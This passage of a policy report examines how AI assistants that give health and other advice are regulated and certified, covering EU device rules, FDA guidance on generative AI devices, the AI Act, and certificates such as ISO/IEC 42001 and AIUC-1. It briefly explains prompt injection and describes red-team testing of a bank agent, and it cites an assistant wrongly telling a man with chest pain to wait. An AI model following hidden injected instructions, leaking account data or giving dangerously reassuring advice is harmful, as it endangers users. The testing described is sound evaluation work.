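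The secrecy of the European files makes it hard to get a firmer answer. Wild and colleagues could not see the clinical data that notified bodies had used, so they used assessments that Austria made before deciding whether to pay for a treatment. The 2012 review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a study that asked the British suppliers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the name of the approving body and the clinical data behind the approval. Only four provided them. The same review found just one direct comparison of European and American recall rates, a consulting firm's report funded by an industry association. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) still found very little evidence on European approvals because so little data is public.

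The evidence tends to count against the old European system, but it doesn't show how much of the difference notified bodies caused. It also comes from devices approved under rules the EU has since replaced.

### Stricter rules, then a queue

PIP gave the EU a strong reason to tighten those rules. The 2017 Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory and told notified bodies to test samples of what the factory actually produces, the two checks that might have caught Mas. It also required stronger clinical evidence, especially for implants, and sent some of the riskiest devices to independent expert panels for a second opinion. Much medical software moved out of class I, where makers had been able to approve it themselves.

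The notified bodies had to requalify too. Europe had about 80 for medical devices at the time of the PIP scandal. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had been designated under them. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* records that postponement and later amendments. The certifiers that dropped out presumably included some of the weak ones, which the rules were partly meant to remove.

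But the remaining bodies had to reassess thousands of devices already in use, with more paperwork for each. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. The EU extended the deadlines for older devices several times, which A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes to the continuing lack of capacity at notified bodies. The latest extension runs to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. In the meantime, some manufacturers dropped products with low sales, and pediatric cardiologists warned that they were losing devices they had used for years.

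Patients can be harmed when a device never reaches them, as well as when they get one that should not have been sold. Delay would be an even bigger problem for AI assistants, because a notified body can take a year or more to review one file, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rules again. The proposal would set time limits for assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* also lists an end to fixed five-year recertification, easier classification rules for some devices and special routes for breakthrough products. A separate draft regulation would standardise notified bodies' timelines and make their price quotes and costs more transparent, according to Reed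 Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*.

The proposal is not yet law. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* says the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a final version.

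On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, warned that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from those checks, so the association has a financial interest in keeping them. The warning may still be right, because several of the proposed changes would save time by having outsiders look at devices less often. PIP's fraud went undetected for nine years because outsiders had not looked closely enough.

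### A chatbot with a CE mark

Notified bodies have already certified products built on large language models, the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT. A German company obtained a class IIb certificate for Prof. Valmed, an assistant for medical professionals. VDE (2025), a German technology association that helped the company prepare, called it the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support to reach that class in the EU. Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* makes a broader claim in its title. Both had an interest in calling the certificate a first, since VDE was promoting its own client and Hardian is a consultancy that advises companies on getting such approvals.

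A doctor can type a question to Prof. Valmed much as she would to ChatGPT. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, the model searches a database of selected, validated medical sources and answers with references. The doctor can check whether those sources support the answer, which the man with chest pain would struggle to do.

To apply for such a certificate, a company must settle several questions that the maker of a general-purpose assistant can leave open. It must state in the technical file who will use the product, for which patients and medical conditions, and when nobody should use it. Prof. Valmed, for example, is meant to help professionals make decisions about patients' care. The company must also list the foreseeable harms the product could cause, explain how it has reduced each risk, and supply clinical evidence that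 the product achieves its stated purpose. This work is easier if the product uses a closed set of sources, because a reviewer can at least ask which source an answer should have come from.

Even so, answering "questions from doctors" is a much wider purpose than that of an artificial hip or a thermometer. No reviewer can try every combination of symptoms, drugs and phrasing, so the notified body must have relied on a sample of questions and on the company's argument that the sample was good enough. Outsiders cannot easily judge that argument, because the EU requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software. iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a blog post from another company in the field, reasonably points out that the mark brings real duties on safety, labelling and monitoring after sale, but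 leaves some of clinicians' questions unanswered.

Other makers have chosen a much smaller task. The Swedish company Tandem Health has a class IIa certificate for software that suggests billing and record-keeping codes after a consultation. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes how a clinician chooses from the suggestions before any codes go into the patient's record. A tester can compare the suggested codes with those experienced coders would pick. Such a test is far easier to write than one for medical advice in general.

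Both companies are also bound by the rule that a maker must tell its notified body about any substantial change it plans and wait for approval before selling the changed version. Replacing the language model underneath Prof. Valmed would very probably count as a substantial change, since every answer could change. The company can keep selling the certified version while newer models come out, and its customers will have to choose between the checked product and a more capable one.

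## When does an agency have authority over an assistant's advice?

Prof. Valmed needed a certificate because its maker said it would help doctors decide how to treat patients. A general-purpose assistant can answer many of the same questions without one because its maker does not sell it for medical use. US law makes a similar distinction, so the FDA's authority over an assistant's reply about chest pain depends largely on how the company presents the product.

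### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is, roughly, an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A product is not a device merely because it can be used for one of these purposes. For example, the FDA regulates scalpels but not kitchen knives, even though a kitchen knife can also open an abscess.

The relevant intent is that of the company responsible for the product. The FDA infers it from labels, advertisements, salespeople's claims, the product's design and how it reaches customers. A disclaimer helps the company but is not decisive. If a firm advertised an assistant as "a cardiologist in your pocket", small print saying "not medical advice" would probably not put the product outside the FDA's authority.

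OpenAI sells ChatGPT for writing, programming, homework and nearly everything else, and describes its health features as support for medical care, not as a means of diagnosis or treatment. The FDA could argue that a company plainly intends some medical use if it lets people connect their medical records and counts how many of them ask about health each week. This argument is reasonable, but it is stronger for the health features than for the ordinary chat box, which received most of the health questions in OpenAI's trial.

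The FDA therefore regulates only some health AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted over 1,250 AI-enabled devices in the agency's public database by July 2025, including tools that help radiologists measure tumours. Almost none of them are conversational. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI, which produces new text or images, "in a regulated way".

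There may be one exception. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, describes an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, but Innolitics says the conversation is only the outer layer over a fixed protocol.

### The January 2026 guidance

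In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on two of them.

The first is software for general wellness, such as an app that encourages people to exercise or sleep better. The software must be unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness devices alone, and the new guidance extends this to some wearables that estimate readings such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, provided the maker does not offer the numbers for medical purposes. An assistant's tips on sleep fit this category, but telling a man that his chest pain is probably reflux does not, since reflux and heart attacks are both medical conditions.

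The second is *clinical decision support*, software that helps a health professional decide what to do. To be exempt from device rules, it must work from ordinary medical information, not from scans or raw signals. It must also support the professional's judgment and let her review the basis of each recommendation for herself. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer objects to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* describes the revisions as mostly tighter definitions and extra examples, with substantive changes in only a couple of places.

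The man with chest pain is not a health professional, so the second exclusion does not cover advice to him. Oddly, a chatbot for cardiologists can stay outside device law only if it shows its reasoning to people who can check it, while a general-purpose assistant does not have to show its reasoning at all, as long as its maker does not present it as a medical product.

### Two axes

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, is the agency's fullest discussion so far of conversational products. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster.

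The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that does, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A score for someone's future risk of heart disease is at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is at the second. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

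Under this scheme, a function's risk depends on how serious the condition is as well as on how independently the function acts. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat without a doctor is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Information alone can also be dangerous: according to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

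Softening the wording of advice may not take it outside the FDA's authority. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an output can direct someone's action even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA is also considering whether to judge a conversation as a whole, because a chat that opens with general facts about reflux may end by telling the user to stay at home. It may treat advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA also counts needless trips to hospital as a harm.

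### An exam for software

Conventional software testing compares outputs with the results engineers expect from known inputs, but nobody can list in advance everything a patient might type into an AI device. The FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach, which would assess such a device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Doctors pass examinations and then work under supervision, though no examination covers every case they will meet.

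The examination would be a set of *benchmarks*, standard tests that a developer can run in large numbers without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. One tests whether the device recognises an emergency in time and avoids reassuring people too much. Another tests whether it stays within its task when users try to manipulate it, and refusing too often also counts as a failure. Others test whether it asks the right follow-up questions and whether it gives the same advice when someone rewords the problem. These elements cover faults similar to those that researchers reported in chest-pain and asthma cases, so the list looks well chosen.

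Developers would fix the scoring rules and pass marks before the test. The people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the company that built the underlying model. Innolitics quotes the agency as requiring the same independence when a language model does the judging.

The next step would be *clinical confirmation*, which tests the device in conditions closer to real care. The least demanding method is to run the device on records of real patients' questions. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs alongside live care, but nobody acts on its output. Developers could also have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a full prospective study. The FDA does not expect to need a prospective study every time.

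The law firm Wilson Sonsini points to two choices that could change the result of such a test. The first is whether to test the device alone or the person and the device together. This choice can make a large difference, since models in Bean's study did far better alone than with human users.

The second is what to compare the device with. It could be compared with a panel of good clinicians or with the care the person would otherwise have received. A man at home at eleven at night may have no other advice until morning, so an assistant could be much worse than a cardiologist and still help him. But he might otherwise have called an ambulance, and almost any assistant would look good if its developer assumed that he would do nothing.

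Some specialists doubt that the new vocabulary adds much. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that benchmarks and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation. Her more serious complaint is that the FDA does not explain how to specify what a device has to do when its outputs vary and its behaviour may keep changing. Makers normally write that specification first and derive their pass marks from it.

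That gap is a problem for any chatbot, and a bigger one for a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA would tie the choice of tests and the amount of evidence to the device's intended use, even in an examination modelled on medical licensing. Such an examination might seem to suit a product with open-ended uses because a medical licence lets a doctor treat almost anything. It could work for a product that its maker offers as a broad medical adviser, but an examiner would have little to start from if the maker has not stated any medical purpose.

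### The model underneath

Innolitics quotes the FDA's position on general-purpose models, which is that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Under this approach, a company that builds a medical product on somebody else's model would have to test the finished product, with its own instructions, safeguards and screens. Good scores for the bare model would not be enough. This is sensible because those additions can change the advice a lot, but it leaves the model's developer, which knows the most about the model, outside the process.

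The FDA suggests a partial remedy, a confidential file that a model's developer could submit voluntarily. It might describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's commitment to give notice of updates. Makers of medical products could then refer to the file, with permission, in their own applications. Submitting the file would not make the model approved for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

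Updates are a harder problem because the developer of the underlying model can change it without any decision by the device maker. A maker can already use a *predetermined change control plan* to get certain future changes approved in advance, but this suits foreseeable changes. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer surveillance afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each major change, have independent clinicians read samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

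Innolitics thinks this trade would clearly be good for both regulators and companies. It would certainly help companies like Innolitics's own clients, which could start earning money before paying for the most expensive evidence. Lenz is more cautious, noting that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that some of the surveillance may require new legal powers. The trade is worthwhile only if the agency is ready to act when monitoring finds bad results, because otherwise the public just gets a product with less evidence behind it.

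All of this applies only to devices, and the FDA gives no new test for deciding whether a chatbot is one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this question a threshold issue of critical importance to many developers. Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies that have treated their tools as outside the FDA's reach to reconsider, especially if they offer health information to patients. That may be prudent advice for a client, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives a safer reading of the law, which is that the existing policy on decision support has not changed.

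### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 responses, with widely varying advice.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, called for oversight based on risk that would protect patients and still leave room for innovation. It had been more specific in April, in letters to Congress about chatbots and mental health. It wanted to close what it saw as a loophole that lets companies avoid regulators by saying a product is not for medical use. According to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, the association argued that regulatory status should depend on what the technology does.

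Such a rule would put the chest-pain reply under the FDA's authority, regardless of OpenAI's terms of service. It would also cover much else. Search engines and online forums discuss chest pain too, so Congress would have to explain why an assistant is different. The best reason is probably that an assistant, unlike a medical encyclopedia, gives a person advice about their own symptoms.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, wants to keep the present boundary. In its letter, it asked the FDA to decide first whether each function meets the statutory definition of a device, and only then to consider risk. It supported using the two axes to guide how much evidence a maker should provide, but did not want them to become, in effect, a new classification system, and it asked for clear criteria with worked examples. It also agreed that adding "talk to your doctor"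 does not make directive advice less directive.

The Chamber disliked the word "competency" because a good score might suggest that a machine has a doctor's general ability. It preferred tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case is urgent. Companies benefit from narrower tests, but Bean's results support the Chamber's argument.

In its letter, the Chamber also warned against treating tools as riskier merely because patients use them. It contrasted a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that tells them to change their medication immediately. By that reasoning, late-night advice on chest pain is riskier, because it is urgent and no clinician sees the reply before the man acts on it.

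In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors lobbied the FDA to make technology companies answerable for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Providers have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to developers, but they are right that a clinic cannot inspect a model that its developer keeps secret. MedTech Dive reported that medical groups had taken a similar position in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, while device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules.

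### Licences, false claims and investment advice

Even if an assistant is not a device, other laws may apply to what it tells people.

American states license doctors, therapists and lawyers. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has asked Congress for a similar federal ban, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

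These laws work best against products presented as therapists or doctors. When someone talks about his troubles with a general-purpose assistant, it is much less clear that the company is offering therapy. California's rule would not cover the reflux reply as long as the assistant did not pose as a physician, so a company can comply fully and still give bad advice.

Licensing also complicates the FDA's plans. State boards oversee doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a device that passes a doctor's examination and does a doctor's work might seem to fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over such devices and expect confusion among regulators.

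**Consumer protection.** The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, without first deciding whether a product is a device or a service. For example, it alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence.

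The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices is the most flexible route, and it suits a product that gives advice on everything. But most deception cases begin with a claim by the company. A developer that warns users to check important answers has promised little, and the FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, which generally means proving substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid.

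**Financial advice.** In the United States, a business that gives advice about securities for compensation generally has to register as an investment adviser, and then owes its clients a duty to act in their interest. Publishers of general financial commentary are exempt. An assistant resembles both, because the company sells everyone the same subscription but a reply may concern one person's savings.

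A regulator's authority is simpler to establish once a firm has registered. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the adviser Global Predictions, partly for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) similarly distinguishes specialised financial tools from general-purpose chatbots.

### Europe's two tracks

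Unlike US device law, the EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with general-purpose AI directly. It sets one group of duties for the models and another for particular uses.

The first track covers general-purpose *models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, whatever people use them for. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Because the most powerful models may pose "systemic" risks, their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

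These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on sale before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules concentrates on four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It would clearly cover an assistant that helped someone produce a chemical weapon, but not one that told a man having a heart attack to sleep it off. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader and mentions public health, so the AI Office could argue that slightly bad medical advice to hundreds of millions of people qualifies. It would need evidence about real conversations to make that case, and the developers hold most of that evidence.

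The second track covers *high-risk systems*, and intended purpose again determines which systems qualify. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and judging who is creditworthy. It also counts AI as high-risk in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, arrange for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

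A hospital that sets up a general-purpose assistant to sort emergency patients can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. Someone at home asking the assistant about chest pain does not alone make it high-risk, because neither that person nor the developer has set it up for sorting emergency patients.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate proposal would keep most of the high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices. For at least the next year, Europe's rules for general-purpose AI will be in force rather than its high-risk rules, and they were not written to address everyday advice.

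### What an agency can do, and what holds it back

Public agencies have powers that certifiers lack. UL can ask to see a factory's records, but a manufacturer that objects can give up the mark. The FDA can inspect a device maker even if it objects, order the recall of a dangerous device, and ask a court to seize goods or stop sales. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

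An agency may also be able to require information from companies it hasn't accused of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children. A certifier could get comparable information only from companies that wanted its mark.

An assistant would be easier to recall than Federal Pacific's breakers, which are still in people's walls. A developer can replace a model for all its users within hours, but it cannot take back the advice the old model gave and may not know who acted on that advice.

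Agencies are slow to write rules, however. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy one product at a time. In 2020 it approved the first of companies' plans for future changes to their devices, well before Congress had expressly authorised such plans. This approach works only for companies that apply, and the maker of an assistant that is not a device has no reason to apply.

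Expertise is scarce too. The US health department set out to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA in 2025, and developers can usually pay AI specialists far more than a government can. The FDA still has much to learn from others. Its August questions included how many test cases are enough and whether qualified outside bodies could keep secret test sets or carry out parts of the examination. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA pointed to an existing scheme for accrediting laboratories as a possible model, so private certifiers might do some of the testing even under an agency's authority.

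Gaps between agencies' mandates may be the hardest weakness to fix. One user might ask an assistant about chest symptoms, a tax deduction, a landlord and cleaning products. The FDA might have authority over the medical question if the assistant were a medical device. Tax authorities supervise some paid tax preparers, and state courts and bar associations decide who may practise law. No agency has obvious authority over the question about cleaning products unless the answer amounts to help with a weapon. Each of these bodies could do its job properly without any of them reviewing the assistant as a whole.

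## Which AI certificates exist, and what do they test?

A private certifier is not limited to one agency's mandate, so with the developer's agreement it could check an assistant's replies on chest pain, tax and cleaning products under a single standard. None of the main AI certificates does this. They cover how a company manages its AI work, an agent that a business has deployed, or the most dangerous abilities of a new model.

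| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does it cover? | A company's management of AI | An AI agent in use | The most powerful models, and the auditors who check them |
| Who writes the standard? | Delegates from national standards bodies | AIUC, a start-up that also sells insurance for agents | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
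| What is the evidence? | Policies, records and interviews | Documents, plus attacks on the agent | Probably outside tests before release, and incident reports |
| How long does it last? | Usually three years, with yearly audits | A year, with technical retests every quarter | Undecided |
| What does it leave out? | Whether the AI's answers are right | Agents, tools and versions that the vendor did not submit | Probably everyday advice |

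### How a company manages its AI

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Companies hire a separate certification body to certify them, because neither organisation does so itself. A national accreditation organisation normally checks that the certification body is competent. For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the American audit firm Schellman had certified it.

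The auditors first read the company's policies, then interview staff and look at records. They check that particular people are responsible for AI risks, that the company assesses how its systems could affect users and others, and that it follows up when something goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company may leave some out if it can justify doing so. The company also decides which of its products and departments the certificate covers, so a buyer has to read the certificate's scope as well as its title.

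ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for an assistant's answers. A developer could have an excellent procedure for reviewing medical advice, document every review, and still release an assistant that tells a man having a heart attack to wait until morning. TÜV Rheinland's auditors also found sound procedures at the breast-implant maker PIP. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* makes the same distinction, noting that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system, not how an AI agent behaves.

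A management certificate still has some value. A company that logs complaints and makes someone responsible for them is more likely to notice repeated bad advice, and an outside tester or regulator will need those logs. But a user who saw the certificate next to the chat box would probably think that someone had checked the answers.

### Attacking an agent every quarter

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by venture capital, launched it in 2025 for *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. AIUC pitches it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an audit report that American businesses often want from a software supplier before they trust it with their data. SOC 2 does not cover risks particular to agents.

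The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The risks it covers include agents taking unauthorised actions and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

An accredited auditor collects the vendor's documents and writes the report. Schellman, which also certified Anthropic's management system, was the first auditor AIUC accredited. AIUC runs the technical tests itself. If a bank submits an agent that answers its phones, testers might pose as a customer's impatient son, ask for the balance of his mother's account, and keep changing the story when the agent refuses. They can count how often the agent reveals the balance and repeat the same attacks after the bank makes changes.

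AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. This is more often than a notified body normally visits a device maker, and it suits a product whose vendor may replace the underlying model at any time. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates, advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results.

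He also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows the audit includes. A company could submit its simplest agent and show the certificate to customers who are buying a more powerful one. Some controls in the safety and society domains require judgment, and a vendor can satisfy these with documents alone. This gap matters for advice because deciding how urgently to send someone to hospital takes that kind of judgment.

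In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents, announced an insurance policy for its agents that was tied to AIUC-1 certification. This is more useful to a business customer than a seal alone, because an insurer has agreed to pay for some of the losses if the agent fails. But insurance does not mean the agent gives good advice, since an insurer can cover a fairly risky product if the premium is high enough and the policy excludes the worst risks.

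### One company with four jobs

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser considers this the scheme's most serious weakness and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC set a hard test, it would lose a certification client and probably an insurance client.

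AIUC also accredits the auditors. For ISO/IEC 42001, an outside accreditation organisation can suspend a careless certifier, and the American accountants' professional body governs SOC 2. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside body. The vendor also chooses its own auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" audits have put SOC 2's credibility at risk.

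His closest precedent is the credit-rating business, in which companies pay the agencies that rate them. Those agencies gave inflated ratings to many securities before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their company's insurance business gives it the opposite incentive, because AIUC bears the losses if it certifies a bad agent and then insures it.

This reply is good but incomplete. The rating agencies generally did not own the bonds they rated, so they could collect their fees and leave investors with the losses. AIUC's position is closer to that of the fire insurers who backed William Merrill's laboratory.

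The strength of the reply depends partly on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Young insurance businesses commonly pass most of their risk to larger insurers. If AIUC does the same, a bad certificate might only hurt its reputation somewhat and raise the price it pays for cover the next year, while certification fees arrive immediately. Its investors may also care more about fast growth than about claims that could take years to arrive. The larger insurers would then have more reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests, and it would matter whether they could see the results.

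The other difficulty is that liability insurance covers only harms for which the insured company owes somebody money. If a voice agent gives away a customer's savings, the customer will notice and complain. But if an assistant wrongly tells a man with chest pain to wait and he has a heart attack, his family may never connect it with the chat, and an insurer that receives no claim learns nothing from the mistake. So the founders' argument is much stronger for refunds, leaks and unauthorised payments than for medical advice.

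AIUC could answer some of this by publishing figures like UL's early pass rate. Buyers would learn more from AIUC-1's failure rate and the insurance claims on certified and uncertified agents than from either side's arguments about incentives. For now, Zeltser advises treating an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, and checking which agent they tested.

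### Hospitals, health software and UL

In health care, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up a governance structure for AI, protect patients' data, tell patients when AI is involved, train staff, monitor how well tools perform, check them for bias, and report safety problems confidentially. The two organisations said a voluntary certificate would follow.

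Hospitals have reason to take the Joint Commission seriously because its ordinary accreditation helps them qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. An AI certificate from the Commission would still be voluntary. It would apply to the hospital and show that someone there is responsible for monitoring the software, though another hospital could use the same software without monitoring it.

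URAC, an accreditor that works more with pharmacies, insurers and telehealth companies, started a programme for health AI in 2025. It has separate tracks for organisations that develop AI tools and those that use them. This is sensible because a developer knows how a tool was built and a clinic knows what happens to its patients. Both tracks mainly assess the organisation and its procedures.

None of this applies to the man using an assistant on his phone at home, because no hospital or clinic chose it for him or monitors its replies. OpenAI or Google could in principle seek accreditation as a developer of health AI, but a company that describes its assistant as a general-purpose product would then have to accept that it is also a health product, which might affect how the FDA treats it.

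UL Solutions has extended its mark to AI by starting with physical products. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, requires the maker to write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is safe enough for its purpose. An assessor then looks for flaws in the argument. This is a more promising model for AI than UL's older method, such as hitting a radio with a weight, because nobody can list every situation a car will meet. UL Solutions has also begun to certify products with AI built into them under a newer document, UL 3115. However, a car or a home energy system still has a known job, and the safety case starts from that job.

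### A FINRA for AI

Certificates for the most powerful models hardly existed in the summer of 2026, but several leaders of the companies that build them said they wanted an overseer. The US government had begun to intervene case by case. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

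On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Although FINRA is called a self-regulator, brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

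Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that under Hassabis's plan, developers would share a model with the body up to 30 days before release. Technical experts would work with government agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

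Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a tougher approach, in which a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan similar to Hassabis's. It would have created an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC, with Wall Street and Silicon Valley helping set its safety standards. By mid-July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Claims Journal noted that several basic questions were still open, including what the regulator would test, who would fund it, and what the SEC would do.

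Inside the administration, officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it went no further. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. Li, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both could be true, since officials may have lost interest because the two executives objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

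### The laboratories' own authority

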